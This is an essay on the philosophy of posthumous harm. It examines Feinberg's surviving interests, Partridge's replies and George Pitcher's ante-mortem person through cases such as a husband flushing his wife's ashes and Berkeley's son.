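# George Pitcher's ante-mortem person and whether the dead can be harmed

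## The missing victim: Feinberg and Partridge before Pitcher

Posthumous harm is harm to a person from an event that happens after that person has died. Philosophers have disputed since the 1970s whether it exists. In "The Misfortunes of the Dead" (1984), George Pitcher held that the victim is the person who was once alive, whom he called the ante-mortem person, and most later defences of posthumous harm have followed his approach. He was joining an existing argument between two other American philosophers, Joel Feinberg and Ernest Partridge.

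In a case from David Boonin's *Dead Wrong* (2019), retold in Asker's *Posthumous Harm and Changing Desires* (2024), Alice wants her ashes scattered at the top of her favourite mountain. After her death, her husband, Ted, flushes them down the toilet. Suppose Alice never suspected he would. Then her thoughts and feelings would have been the same if Ted had scattered the ashes on the mountain. Has he harmed her?

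In *Posthumous Harm*, a survey of the debate, Heathwood (2025) gives the impression that most people say no when asked in general terms whether events after death can harm the dead. Yet many of the same people would think that Ted wronged Alice.

The puzzle arises only if death is the end of her. If Alice lived on somewhere as a conscious being, Ted's act could distress her in the ordinary way. The debate therefore assumes that there is no afterlife, and Heathwood assumes something stronger, that a person stops existing altogether at the moment of death. (Some philosophers think that a person carries on for a while as a corpse. This would not help much, since some deaths leave no corpse, and Alice is ash before Ted does anything.)

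Whether dying was bad for Alice is a separate question. On the leading account of why death is bad, her death was bad for her if her life would have been better had she not died then. Someone who cares only about pleasure and pain can accept this, since death may have deprived Alice of years of pleasure. They can still deny that Ted's act harms her, since it takes no pleasure from her.

### Harm as a thwarted interest

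Feinberg took his account of harm from the law. On this account, an event harms a person when it thwarts one of that person's interests. To have an interest in something is to have a stake in how it turns out, and so to stand to gain or lose by it. Feinberg's *Harm and Self-Interest* (1977) traces the word "stake" to gambling, where it means the amount a bettor puts at risk. He conceded that the definition might be circular, since one can explain a stake by gain and loss or the other way round, but he kept it because the word "stake" brings out how closely interests and risks are connected.

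The three main kinds of theory of well-being differ on whether Alice had a stake in where her ashes went. Hedonism counts only pleasant and painful experiences, and Ted's act changes none of hers. On a desire theory, it is bad for people when what they want doesn't happen, even if they never find out, and Alice wanted her ashes scattered on the mountain. An objective-list theory counts several things as good or bad for people whatever their attitudes, so the answer depends on the list. If the list includes false belief, and Alice died believing that Ted would scatter her ashes, his act adds a false belief to her life. If it includes degrading treatment, putting her ashes in the toilet may be bad for her even if she never cared about her remains.

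Two of the three theories thus leave room for posthumous harm, but that does not settle much, because philosophers disagree about which theory is true. There is also an objection to posthumous harm that does not depend on hedonism.

### Nobody there to harm

The objection goes back to Epicurus, who aimed it at the fear of death. In his letter to Menoeceus, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Death* (2002) discusses, he argued that death is absent while we exist, and that once it arrives we no longer do. He held that everything good or bad lies in sensation, which is hedonism, and anyone who thinks that a thwarted wish is bad in itself will reject it. He also held that a person and that person's death never coincide. This second claim does not depend on hedonism, and it applies to Ted and the ashes too. The missing subject problem is that harm needs someone to suffer it, and by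 the time Ted acts, Alice no longer exists.

It rests on what philosophers call the existence requirement, the principle that something can be bad in itself for a person at a time only if the person exists at that time. The words "in itself" are needed because an event may harm someone who does not exist yet. Heathwood imagines a company that dumps toxic waste near the house where a boy named Jules will be born two years later. The dumping may well harm Jules, but what is bad in itself for him is presumably the illness, and he exists when he is ill. If the requirement holds and Alice stopped existing at death, nothing can be bad in itself for her at any moment after it. The harm could still fall earlier, while she was alive, or at no particular time, and defenders of posthumous harm have tried both answers.

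Aristotle is usually cited against Epicurus. He reported a common belief that good and evil can befall a dead man, such as honours and dishonours or the good and bad fortunes of his children, "as much as for one who is alive but not aware of them". Defenders of that belief from Feinberg onwards have relied on this comparison with harm that makes no difference to the victim's experience. The comparison does not by itself answer Epicurus, because a man whose neighbours mock him behind his back still exists, even though he is unaware of the mockery.

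### Feinberg's surviving interests

The first extended discussion of posthumous harm in Western philosophy may be Feinberg's *The Rights of Animals and Unborn Generations* (1974), a paper on which kinds of being can have rights. Feinberg set out the case that the dead have no rights because a dead man is a corpse, mere things have no interests, and what cannot have interests cannot have rights. He had already accepted the principle behind this argument, that a being without awareness, belief, desire or purpose has no interests, and so nothing can benefit it. Yet he thought that we owe it to the Kennedy brothers not to spread damaging lies about them. To explain this, he treated the interests that people had while alive as somehow surviving their deaths. He admitted that this sounded paradoxical and allowed that it might be a kind of fiction, though one that most living people have a real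 interest in maintaining.

Three years later, Feinberg had dropped the talk of fiction. *Harm and Self-Interest* starts from a distinction he borrowed from the moral philosopher W. D. Ross, between the fulfilment of a want and the satisfaction of the person who has it. A want is fulfilled when the thing wanted comes about. Satisfaction is the contentment a person normally feels on believing that it has. Either can occur without the other. A man may get the post he has wanted for years and find it joyless, or feel content because a friend has lied to him about getting it. Feinberg argued that whether an interest is harmed depends on fulfilment. Alice's death had made her satisfaction impossible whatever Ted did, but her want could still be fulfilled until he flushed the ashes away.

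This explains what goes wrong when Ted acts, but it doesn't identify a victim. For Feinberg, the victim is the interest that suffers the setback. "The true subjects of harms are interests", he wrote, and talk of harming men and women is a convenient shorthand. Alice's interest in her own health ends with her body, but her concern for other people, for public causes, and for what others think of her can outlast her. If her interest in the mountain also survives, Ted's act has a victim.

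Feinberg also compared surviving interests to the debts and claims of an estate, in a passage quoted in *The interests of the dead* (2006). The comparison doesn't help much, because a debt outlives the debtor only because a living creditor still has a claim and there is property left to pay it from. If no one could collect, it is hard to say what would remain of the debt, and when Alice's interest survives her, no one is in the creditor's position. By 1984 Feinberg had given up the idea that interests are the real victims and had moved to a view like Pitcher's. Heathwood reports that he gave it up because he had come to think it turned each interest into a little person.

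Feinberg also had an argument that did not depend on free-standing interests. People mostly want things that happen outside their own experience and in the future, such as a daughter finishing school or a party winning an election. He reasoned that things must therefore be able to go well or badly for a person outside that person's experience and after their biological life has ended.

### Partridge's reply

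Partridge answered both arguments in 1981 while granting most of what Feinberg had said. He accepted Ross's distinction and agreed that people want the thing itself, not just a pleasant feeling about it. But he argued that an event counts as fulfilment only if somebody desires it, and once Alice is dead, nobody desires that her ashes go to the mountain. In his view, death removes the point of fulfilment along with the possibility of satisfaction.

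Partridge allowed that it is sometimes useful to speak of interests as if they existed apart from people. Economists speak of "the market" this way, but if challenged, they can point to actual buyers and sellers. Someone who speaks of the interests of the dead has no such people to identify. Here Partridge could use against Feinberg his own principle that a being without desires or purposes has no interests.

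Partridge also granted that people can be related to things outside their own lifetimes. A woman alive today can think about the trial of Socrates, and Solomon Guggenheim, though dead, is still the benefactor of people who enjoy his museum. But Partridge argued that having an interest is different, because by Feinberg's own definition it means standing to gain or lose, and the dead can do neither. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes him as saying that "after death no events can alter a moment of a person's life". An interest that survived its holder would be a relation with only one end, which he compared to the sound of one hand clapping.

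If not existing and wanting nothing at present disqualifies Alice, it seems also to disqualify people who will be born a century from now, and so to remove any duty to leave them a habitable planet. Partridge answered that the living can affect the conditions in which future people will live, by using up resources or fouling the air, but cannot change a life that is over. On this view, the dead are ruled out because nothing anyone does now can make any difference to how their lives went, not because they lack desires now. This fits the case of Jules, whose illness is still in the future when the company dumps its waste.

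Partridge's reply is strong against the claim that interests can exist without an owner, but his own example suggests that it is weaker against the idea that events after a person's death can make that person's life worse.

Each new visitor to the museum makes Guggenheim the benefactor of one more person. A visit after his death changes nothing in the years he lived, yet it helps settle how much good his gift did. Perhaps what Ted does can likewise settle whether Alice's wish was fulfilled. Partridge would answer that a victim of harm must have a stake in the outcome, while a benefactor need not. But he and Feinberg disagree precisely about whether someone can lose only through a change within the life itself, and Partridge asserts his position more than he argues for it. He did see what consistency required, and reluctantly accepted that a distant slander does not harm a living person if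 it never affects them in any way.

### Wrong without harm

Partridge still thought that slandering the dead and breaking promises to them are morally wrong, and that people have a duty to respect the wishes of the dead. But he did not think that harm to the dead explains why. *The interests of the dead* wrongly presents him as denying that the living have any responsibilities to the dead.

Partridge's explanation starts with the living. People can imagine a world without themselves in it, and they value other people and causes in themselves, so they want to make arrangements that will hold after they die. They can rely on these arrangements only if survivors generally keep them, so anyone who wants their own will honoured has a reason to uphold the practice of honouring wills. This is the social contract Partridge had in mind.

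Partridge used Alfred Nobel as an example. Suppose Nobel's family had overturned his will and spent the money on hospitals and orphanages. Nobel's life would have been no different, and the money would have done good. But if people knew that heirs felt free to do this whenever they thought the dead were beyond harm, few would make such bequests, and Nobel might never have set up his prizes in such a society. Partridge regarded the Nobel Prize as a benefit society gets from its practice of honoring the wishes of the dead.

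This is a persuasive account of why there should be laws about wills, but it explains Ted's case less well. Suppose that he flushes the ashes in an empty house, tells everyone that he climbed the mountain, and never reveals the truth. Nobody's confidence in the practice falls. Partridge can say that a rule worth having covers secret breaches too, so Ted still acts wrongly. But the people with a stake in the rule are the living, who want others to honour their own last wishes. The duty concerns Alice, but the reasons for it are other people's interests, so the account doesn't explain how Ted wrongs her. Most people who condemn Ted would say that he let Alice down, and they would say so before thinking about anyone else's last wishes.

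Partridge anticipated something like this complaint. He imagined a critic pointing out that a decent person thinks "I owe it to poor George", without thinking about the stability of institutions. He granted that decent people probably do think this way, but replied that this describes their motives without justifying them. He held that justification belongs to someone who stands back and asks which rules a society should have. The distinction is fair, but it leaves the thought about George as a useful sentiment, true at best in a loose or figurative sense. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes to Partridge the view that the dead can suffer wrongs though not harms, but his own wording is more guarded. He says that the acts are wrong and that the dead "deserve" better only in a manner of speaking.

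Ted might wrong Alice without harming her. Chan (2023), in *David Boonin, Dead Wrong*, a review of Boonin's book, observes that breaking a deathbed promise may be wrong simply because it breaks a promise. If Ted had given Alice his word, she would be the one he failed, but in Boonin's case she only has a wish. One could appeal instead to a right she had over her remains, or simply to the fact that Ted acts against her wishes. Heathwood lists both among the possible explanations, but he also points out that anyone who thinks a person must exist at a time to be harmed then may think the same about having one's rights violated. Partridge objected to Feinberg that we cannot owe something to a person when there is no such person, and this objection applies as much to the claim that Ted owes Alice something as to the claim that he harms her.

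## Pitcher's argument that the living person is the one harmed

Pitcher started with wrongs because people find it easier to believe that the dead can be wronged than that they can be harmed. If a man doesn't keep a promise he made to a dying friend, he has broken his promise to that friend, and if he falsely accuses the friend of a crime after the funeral, he has slandered that friend. Hauskeller (2017), in *George Pitcher on the Misfortunes of the Dead*, quotes Pitcher as saying that such examples make it "abundantly clear" that the dead can be victims of injustice, slander and betrayal. Pitcher also acknowledged that it is hard to see how anyone could wrong the dead, who, "if they exist at all, are so much dust" (quoted in Franchitti, 2026, *I Owe It To Her*).

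His answer is that we can describe a dead person in two ways. Someone who talks about Alice today may mean Alice as she was at some stage of her life, or Alice as she is now, which is ash. Pitcher called these the ante-mortem person and the post-mortem person. The ante-mortem person isn't a further being in addition to Alice. She is Alice, described as she was. "All wrongs committed against the dead", Pitcher wrote, "are committed against their ante-mortem selves", and he went on to say the same about harms. The whole argument runs roughly like this:

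1. We can describe a dead person either as she was at some stage of her life or as she is now.
2. When someone wrongs a dead person, the victim is that person as she was in life.
3. An event harms a person when it is contrary to one or more of her more important desires or interests.
4. People have important desires and interests about what happens after they die, and later events can be contrary to these.
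5. An event can harm a person who never becomes aware of it.
6. So an event after a person's death can harm her, and the victim is the person as she was in life.

Scarre, in *The vulnerability of the dead*, thinks some of the resistance to this conclusion comes from an ambiguity in the question "Can the dead be harmed?" It can mean whether something that doesn't exist can suffer harm, and Pitcher agrees that it can't. It can also mean whether events after a death can be bad for the person who used to be alive, and Pitcher claims only that they can.

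Pitcher's argument requires a broad reading of the definition of harm. Alice no longer wants anything when Ted acts, so his act is contrary to a desire of hers only if the definition covers desires she held earlier. Pitcher's two descriptions make that reading feel natural, since Alice, described as she was when alive, does want her ashes on the mountain. But redescribing her doesn't shorten the time between her desire and Ted's act. The redescription alone would not persuade Partridge, who thought that fulfilling a desire loses its point once nobody wants the thing any more.

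Nor do the wrongs lend the harms as much support as one might expect. In a case from Scarre's *Speaking of the Dead* (2012), the jealous Dr Smith waits until Professor Jones is dead and then accuses him of scientific dishonesty. If Jones was keen to go down as an honest scientist, Smith's lie thwarts something he wanted, and so it harms him on Pitcher's definition. If Jones never cared what anyone would say about him after his death, there is nothing to thwart. Yet Scarre leans towards Kant's view that Smith wrongs Jones even then, because he fails to show the respect that any moral agent is due. So Pitcher can't infer a harm from a wrong. What he can take from the wrongs is the identity of the victim: if it is the living Jones whom Smith wrongs, there is no further mystery in saying that it is the living Jones whom he harms, provided he harms anyone. (James Stacey Taylor, a critic of posthumous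 harm, resists even this much. He thinks that there can be wrongdoing that refers to a dead person without being a wrong to that person.)

Treating the living person as the one harmed also changes the claims the dead have on the living. Scarre argues that, on this view, slandering Cleopatra is no more acceptable than slandering Diana, Princess of Wales, apart from the distress to people who knew Diana. Each claim belongs to the woman as she was when alive, so the time since her death doesn't matter, although Cleopatra may well have cared less about twenty-first-century opinion. Similarly, when a patient needs an organ from someone who refused to donate before dying, the conflict is between the interests of two living people, one of whom lived a little earlier.

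Feinberg adopted Pitcher's view in *Harm to Others* (1984), having drawn on Pitcher's paper before it was published. He had previously treated a person's interests as the victim, but now wrote that the subject of the harm is "the living person antemortem, whose interests are squelched". This seems a clear improvement. Scarre points out that it would be odd for a slanderer to have a grudge against a reputation but not against the person whose reputation it was, and a grudge against Alice's interest in the mountain would be just as odd. Feinberg still thought that interests could do well or badly after a person's death, and called them the person's "moral estate". But on his new view the victim is Alice, and her interests explain how Ted harms her.

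### Bishop Berkeley's son

Pitcher's most developed example concerns the philosopher George Berkeley, whose son William died at fourteen. Pitcher imagines that William had a genetic condition that made an early death inevitable, then varies the father's situation.

At first Berkeley knows that his son William will die young, and he is miserable. William's fate is also contrary to one of the things Berkeley wants most. In *Harm and Self-Interest*, Feinberg had called this vicarious harm: when a parent wants a child to flourish for the child's own sake, whatever harms the child harms the parent too. It is therefore hard to tell whether Berkeley is unfortunate because he is miserable or because William will die young.

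Pitcher next supposes that Berkeley doesn't know his son William is going to die young. Berkeley's love for William and William's condition stay the same, but without the knowledge, Berkeley is no longer miserable. Pitcher thinks Berkeley is still unfortunate, because what was bad for him all along was that his son was going to die young.

In the final version of the case, Berkeley dies before William, but his love, his ignorance and his son's condition are unchanged. Pitcher writes that the shadow of a harmful event "can reach back across the chasm even of a person's death", and concludes that Berkeley still had, while alive, the misfortune of having a son who was going to die young.

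This last step changes more than the order of the deaths. A Berkeley who knows nothing of the condition but outlives his son will normally hear of the death and grieve. Someone who thinks that all harm is felt can say that the grief is the harm, and that Berkeley avoids it by dying first. To answer this, Pitcher needs a case in which the father outlives his son but never hears of the death, perhaps because the son has gone abroad. His view covers this case, since he also claims that a son's death harms a loving parent as soon as it occurs, even if the parent learns of it much later or never. If we put this father between the Berkeley who doesn't know of the condition and the Berkeley who dies first, the final step changes only the order of the deaths. But the argument then depends heavily on whether a death the father never hears about really harms him.

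The genetic condition also makes the case easier than most. William has it throughout the time he and his father are both alive, so something in Berkeley's own lifetime can be called his bad luck. Alice's lifetime may contain nothing comparable, since Ted may not have thought of the toilet until after the funeral. Pitcher means his conclusion to cover her too, on the ground that the event was going to happen, so he needs to explain how a later event can make an earlier description true.

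### Harm without awareness

Feinberg's main example of harm without awareness was libel. He imagined someone spreading lies about him among hundreds of people in a remote part of the country, who come to despise him without his ever finding out. Feinberg held that this harms him because he has an interest in a good reputation as such, beyond his interest in avoiding embarrassment or loss of income. He then imagined that, after his death, an enemy forges documents to show that he was an adulterer and a plagiarist, and convinces his widow, children and old colleagues. Since he thought a living person could be harmed without knowing it, he saw no reason why knowledge should be necessary for harm after death.

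Pitcher compared three versions of one story. A man spends thirty years building up an institution, partly for the good he thinks it does and partly for his own glory. In Case A, it collapses in disgrace a month before he dies, but his friends hide this from him and he dies contented. In Case B, it flourishes until his death, starts to fail a month later, and is gone within a year. Case C is like Case B, except that conspirators cause the collapse, breaking solemn promises they had made to him out of malice and envy.

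Feinberg thought it fairly uncontroversial that the founder in Case A suffers a serious harm. The only relevant difference he could see in Case B was that there might seem to be no victim. In 1977 he treated the founder's interests as the victim. On Pitcher's view, the victim is the founder himself, as he was during the thirty years. Feinberg offered Case C to readers who still had doubts. The conspirators plainly betray someone, and he asked who that could be if not the man they made the promises to.

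Kultgen (2022), in *Posthumous Repugnancy*, points out that the libel case can't establish posthumous harm by itself, because a person can be unaware of an event and still be affected by it. A man who never hears the lies may still get cold looks, or lose a job he would otherwise have got, and the harm might lie in those effects. The dead can't be affected in these ways. Pitcher and Feinberg therefore need a case in which the event never makes any difference to the victim's experience.

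Thomas Nagel gave an example of an unfelt misfortune in his essay "Death" (1970). A man's friends betray him, people ridicule him behind his back, and those who are polite to his face despise him, but he never suffers as a result. Nagel thought it absurd to deny that this is a misfortune for him. When Feinberg retold the libel story in *Harm to Others*, he replaced the remote strangers with "a group whose good opinion I covet and cherish". This makes it clearer that the victim has a stake in what they think, but harder to believe that their contempt would never reach him.

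Anyone who denies that Nagel's man is unfortunate probably accepts the experience requirement, the principle that an event can be good or bad for a person only if it affects that person's experience. Heathwood takes this to mean that the person's experience would have been different if the event hadn't occurred. The principle has some appeal, since it is natural to wonder how something can be bad for a person without affecting them. But Robert Nozick's experience machine, which gives people whatever experiences they like while they float in a tank, is a problem for it. Many people judge that a real life would be better for them than a life in the tank that felt the same, even though they could never tell which they had.

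Partridge accepted the comparison between the dead and a living person whom the slander never affects. He could find no logical difference between them, so he held that either both are harmed or neither is. Reversing Feinberg's argument, he reasoned from the conviction that the dead are not harmed to the conclusion that the living person is not harmed either. He required that the slander have no effects at all and that we judge it from the victim's point of view, ignoring what we know as readers of the story. Under those conditions, he said, not a moment of the man's life is different.

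He also offered reasons why the lies seem to harm the victim even if they don't. People can't quite believe that the lies will never get back to the victim, and their sense of harm fades as the audience becomes more remote, from colleagues in the next state to villagers in Borneo. Feinberg tells the story in the first person, which makes the harm easier to imagine. And people may fear that if the lies do no harm, they will have to say the lies aren't wrong.

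All this has some force against the libel case but less against the experience machine, since nothing gets back to the person in the tank and the judgement doesn't seem to depend on anyone having acted wrongly. Berkeley's case is similarly useful. Nobody wrongs Berkeley when William dies, so if we think him unfortunate, we can't really be disapproving of a wrongdoer. But he may seem much less unfortunate than Nagel's man, and someone who feels sorry for Berkeley may really be feeling sorry for William.

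Partridge's insistence on the victim's point of view is also ambiguous. A man's point of view might mean what he can find out or what he cares about. Nagel's man can't find out that his friends are false, but he cares about having loyal friends and has none. Partridge had already agreed that people want the thing itself and not just a pleasant feeling about it, so it is strange for him to count only the losses the man can detect. He answered that we can think a good reputation a fine thing to have without its being good for the person who has it, and that we mistakenly move from the first judgement to the second. Perhaps we do when the gossip is far away, but this explanation is less convincing when the people involved are the man's own friends.

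The problem with Partridge's view is clearest when the betrayed man finds out. Nagel held that discovering a betrayal makes people unhappy because it is bad to be betrayed. If Partridge is right, the betrayal did the man no harm before he discovered it, and whoever tells him the truth brings the harm about. Hauskeller accepts something close to this in his own hypothetical case, where a wife who has a secret affair wrongs her husband but doesn't harm him, and her silence may spare him a misfortune. Some people will find that sensible, but it has an implication that is hard to accept just to avoid saying that Ted harmed Alice: a man whose friends all despise him is exactly as well off as a man whose friends love him, as long as the friends who despise him hide it well enough.

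Partridge may have conceded more than he had to. Someone who accepts the existence requirement can say that Nagel's man is harmed and Alice isn't, because he exists while his friends mock him and she doesn't exist when Ted acts. Partridge couldn't easily say this, because he ruled out harm to the dead on the grounds that nothing can alter a completed life, and a slander without effects doesn't alter a living man's life either. Nagel's example can rebut the experience requirement, but it doesn't help with the missing subject problem, so Pitcher has to solve that with the ante-mortem person alone.

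### Whether harm must change the victim

Walter Glannon and Christopher Belshaw object to Pitcher's definition of harm. Glannon holds that people are harmed only when something causes a real change for the worse in their own body or mind. Belshaw says that talk of harm refers to a person's "internal condition". Both contrast this with changes in a person's relations to other things, which philosophers call Cambridge changes. For example, a woman whose husband dies at sea becomes a widow at that moment, before the news has affected her mind or body. Ted may bring about such a change in Alice, since she becomes someone whose last wish was not fulfilled, but on Glannon's and Belshaw's accounts that isn't enough to harm her.

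Belshaw's version is the more careful of the two. If a doctor conceals a cure from a child who was born deaf, the child gets no worse, yet the doctor has surely harmed her. Belshaw can agree, because he also counts people as harmed when their condition is worse than it would otherwise have been. This also allows him to say that death harms people. But Alice still doesn't count as harmed, because her mind and body would have been just the same if Ted had climbed the mountain. Belshaw is consistent about the living, since he denies that undiscovered betrayal or slander harms them, but this gives his view the same drawback as Partridge's.

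Hauskeller compares wronging people to remembering them, which we can do when they are long gone, and harming them to kicking or kissing them, which requires them to be there. The comparison fits a punch on the nose better than it fits the doctor's case, because the doctor harms the child by leaving her exactly as she is.

Pitcher anticipated the objection. Franchitti quotes his complaint that it is misleading to picture harm as "a kind of alteration in one's metaphysical state". Pitcher could also stop using the word "harm". Heathwood reports Fred Feldman's suggestion that an event might be bad for a person without harming them, because the concept of harm may require the victim to exist at the time. If so, Glannon may be right about what "harm" means, and Ted's act could still be bad for Alice. Pitcher could call it a "misfortune", the word in his title. To answer this, Glannon and Belshaw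 need to show that nothing can be bad for people without affecting their internal condition. That is a claim about well-being, and it can't be settled by the meaning of a word.

Scarre tests that claim with two cases. In the legend, King Priam of Troy lives to see the Greeks destroy his city and kill his children. If he had died while the Greek fleet was still at sea and nobody in Troy suspected an attack, he would have escaped the anguish, and his internal condition would have been fine to the end. But Scarre finds it hard to believe that everything would therefore have been all right with him, because his seemingly lasting achievements were about to be wiped out.

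The second case supports the opposite conclusion. Vin Gough is a painter who longs for critical acclaim, sells almost nothing, and dies poor and miserable, convinced that he has failed. Years later, critics decide that he was a master. His ambition has come true, but it sounds strained to say that his wretched life was going better than he thought.

Scarre explains the reactions to Priam and the painter by saying that well-being has a subjective side, how a life feels, and an objective side, which includes whether its projects succeed. Priam's story draws attention to his projects, while the painter's draws attention to his misery. The reactions would change if these details were different. If Priam had cared only about his own comfort, he would have lost nothing when Troy fell after his death, and a confident painter who worked for posterity would gain from its approval.

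The painter is still a problem for Pitcher. If an event is bad for people when it thwarts one of their important desires, then presumably it is good for them when it fulfils one, whatever their mood. The fame should therefore have done the original Vin Gough some good, even if his misery outweighed it, but Scarre at first says that it apparently did him none. The contrast could also be explained by a possibility Kultgen considers about the real Van Gogh, that he mainly wanted success in his own lifetime. In that case, later fame didn't give him what he wanted. Kultgen doubts that this reply works in the end, but it would at least let Pitcher keep his definition.

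Scarre accuses Belshaw of begging the question. Belshaw imagined an author whose book flops after his death but might have done very well, and noted that the author's experience is the same either way. That counts against posthumous harm only if experience is what matters, and Pitcher denies that it is. So far the accusation is fair. But Belshaw's theory of harm concerns a person's internal condition, which includes more than experience. For example, a tumour makes a man's internal condition worse even before anyone notices it. A philosopher could therefore reject hedonism, count health as good in itself, and still insist that harm has to happen inside the victim, and calling that position subjectivist doesn't answer it.

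Against that position, Scarre has only the Priam case and others like it, which give him no advantage over Belshaw. Belshaw can say that Priam seems unfortunate only because we know how the war ended, much as Partridge said that readers know too much about the slander. But Scarre can fairly claim that he doesn't need everyone to accept an objective theory. He needs only to allow that how a person's projects turn out may count for something alongside how the life felt. Someone who already thinks that Nagel's betrayed man is unfortunate has accepted that things outside a person's mind and body can count.

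## When the harm happens and whether it needs backward causation

Anyone who thinks that Ted harmed Alice should be able to say when she suffered the harm, and both of the obvious answers run into trouble. Heathwood sets out the problem as a dilemma, which goes roughly like this:

1. If an event after a person's death can harm her, she suffers the harm either after her death or before it.
2. She can't suffer it after her death, because she doesn't exist then.
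3. She can't suffer it before her death, because the event would have to act backwards in time.
4. So no event after a person's death can harm her.

Premise 2 applies the existence requirement. Premise 3 rests on the ordinary belief that causes don't come later than their effects. By the time Ted flushes the ashes, Alice's life is over, and he can't go back and make it worse. Pitcher shared this belief about causes but still rejected premise 3. He thought that a son's death far away can harm his father at once without any instantaneous causation across the distance, and that a gap in time is no more of an obstacle to harm than a gap in space.

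### Making true without causing

Pitcher claims, in a passage Hauskeller quotes, that the later event "makes it true" that the victim was already in a harmed condition while alive. He illustrates the phrase with Ronald Reagan, who was president at the time. If the world blows up during the next presidency, then Reagan is already the second-to-last president while he is in office. The explosion doesn't affect anything Reagan does or feels as president, but only makes that description of him true.

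In Heathwood's example, Mia lights a cigarette and announces that it is the last she will ever smoke. Five years later she smokes another, which makes it the case that the earlier cigarette wasn't her last. Nobody would say that she has altered the earlier cigarette. In *Speaking of the Dead*, Scarre calls this "backward signification" and gives the example of Simon, who studies late into the night for an exam that he goes on to fail. His studying was in vain, though he couldn't have known that at the time.

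Alice's wish is similar because it is about the future. While she is alive, she wants her ashes to go to the mountain, and whether this wish will come true depends on what Ted does later. When he flushes the ashes, he settles that it was not going to come true. On Pitcher's definition of harm, it was therefore a misfortune for Alice, while she was alive, that her ashes were not going to reach the mountain.

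Pitcher's presidential example works only if "last but one" means that Reagan is the last but one of all the presidents there will ever be. Pitcher needs this sense because he wants a fact about Reagan's own time in office, not one that begins with the explosion. People often use such phrases to mean "last but one so far", and in that sense the description can change after a person's death. In *The vulnerability of the dead*, Scarre mentions that Pope John Paul I, long dead, stopped being the penultimate pope when John Paul II died and the cardinals elected a successor.

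In a passage Ott quotes in *Are There Duties To The Dead?*, Feinberg denied that the harm "suddenly" becomes true when the later event happens. He thought it only becomes apparent then. In his view, the harm begins when the victim comes to care enough about something for it to be one of his interests. From then on, "he was playing a losing game". So if Alice first set her heart on the mountain at forty, her misfortune begins at forty, not at her birth or her funeral. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains Pitcher's view, she is worse off whenever she has the desire, and only then.

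### Whether the future has to be settled

Hauskeller thinks that Pitcher can avoid backward causation only by giving up an open future. In 2017 he updated the presidential example. If Donald Trump turned out to be the last American president, it would be true that Barack Obama had been the second to last. Hauskeller denies that this could already be true in 2017, because then no one could follow Trump, and everything in the future would happen necessarily. Ott also thinks that Pitcher and Feinberg need determinism, but he doesn't count this as an objection because he finds determinism plausible.

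The objection mistakenly treats what will happen as what must happen. Suppose someone had said in 2017 that Joe Biden would be the next president. The prediction would have been correct, but its truth wouldn't have forced anyone to vote for him. If Biden had lost, the prediction would have been wrong all along. Similarly, if Ted had climbed the mountain, it would always have been true that Alice was going to get her wish. Scarre is careful to say that a slandered professor's project "wasn't going to succeed", not that it was "doomed to fail".

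Some philosophers think that statements about an undecided future are neither true nor false until the time comes. If they are right, Feinberg can't say that the harm was true all along. Heathwood thinks Alice's desire would then become frustrated only when Ted acts. This still wouldn't be backward causation or undo anything that had happened, since Ted's act would only settle an open question about her life. But it would make the ante-mortem view considerably stranger, because the harm would belong to Alice's last years, yet someone who knew every truth on the day she died would not have known about it.

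If there are truths about the future, Pitcher can also answer another of Hauskeller's complaints. Hauskeller imagines that he has written a masterpiece, which perishes soon after his death. Two centuries later someone finds a secret copy and he becomes famous, but after another few centuries everyone forgets him again. His life seems to turn from good to bad, then to good, then back to bad. Aristotle similarly thought it absurd that a dead man should be happy one moment and wretched the next. But on Feinberg's version, the only thing that changes after death is how much other people know about how the life went.

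### Is harming like smoking a last cigarette?

Being the last president but one is neither good nor bad for Reagan. Taylor, who argues in *Death, Posthumous Harm, and Bioethics* (2012) that posthumous harm is impossible, accepts that later events can innocently make earlier descriptions true. He asks Pitcher's defenders to show that this is just as innocent when the description is "harmed". (Taylor has also written in defence of Pitcher's account against some of its standard criticisms, but the book rejects it.)

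Heathwood first replies that Ted's act makes it the case that Alice, while alive, had a desire that was going to be frustrated, which everyone should find as unproblematic as the case of Mia's cigarette. He then adds the principle that people who have a frustrated desire at some time are worse off at that time because of it. It follows that Alice was worse off while she was alive, and neither step involves backward causation.

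This seems to answer the charge of backward causation, but the answer depends entirely on the principle, which David Velleman rejects. He holds that people think of a person's well-being at a given time as "a fact intrinsic to the present", and not as a relation to the future. If Velleman is right, Alice was exactly as well off on her last day as she would have been with a more faithful husband. So the disagreement is about what well-being is, and Pitcher's examples of presidents and cigarettes can't settle it, because they don't involve anyone's being well or badly off.

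Joan Callahan raised a different worry about timing. If Alice is harmed while she is still alive, then Ted seems to be to blame for it while she is still alive, perhaps years before he thinks of the toilet. Raymond Belliotti answers that Ted need not be to blame until he acts, even if the harm comes earlier. This seems right, since blame and harm also occur at different times in ordinary cases. The company that dumps toxic waste is to blame from the day it does so, although Jules won't be born for two years and falls ill only after that.

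### Harms that come before their causes in life

A more serious problem concerns people who are still alive when the bad event happens. Waluchow (1986), in *Feinberg's Theory of “Preposthumous” Harm*, criticizes Feinberg but says that the objection applies to Pitcher too. If an interest thwarted after death harms people from the moment they acquire it, the same should be true of interests thwarted during life, so ordinary harms would also come before the events that give rise to them. Feinberg could restrict his account to posthumous harms, but Waluchow finds it difficult to see what would justify treating the two differently. Normally we would say that a future victim is *going to be* harmed. We can't say this about Alice, because she will be dead by then. That explains why Feinberg wants an earlier date for her harm, but it doesn't show that the earlier date is correct.

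Ott illustrates the problem with identical twins, Mrs White and Mrs Black, who are born equally healthy in 1960. In 2015 a gardening accident leaves Mrs White paralysed. According to Ott, Pitcher and Feinberg must say that Mrs White is already substantially worse off than her sister in 1960, and that the accident leaves her no worse off than she was before it, at least as far as her interests go. He thinks this is a reason to reject their account.

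The case is less damaging than Ott suggests. A newborn has no desires about 2015, so on Feinberg's dating Mrs White is not yet harmed in 1960. After the accident, she will want every day to do things she no longer can. Each of these desires is frustrated at the time she has it, so her life does get worse in 2015, even before counting any pain. But suppose that at ten she already wants to be able to run about all her life. Then Pitcher's defender has to say that she is a little worse off than her sister even while they chase each other round the garden. People sometimes feel sorry for a child in an old photograph who had no idea what was coming, but it is hard to tell whether they pity her for something that was already bad for her or only for what lay ahead.

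Pitcher treated the living and the dead slightly differently. He dated the harm to a living father from the moment of his son's death, but if the father dies first, the harm has to come before the son's death. Pitcher could remove the difference by dating the harm of every frustrated desire to the time when the person has the desire, whether the frustrating event comes before or after the person's death. This is the most consistent form of the ante-mortem view. But as Steven Luper points out, people don't usually think they have got what they want until it happens, and presumably the same goes for failing to get it.

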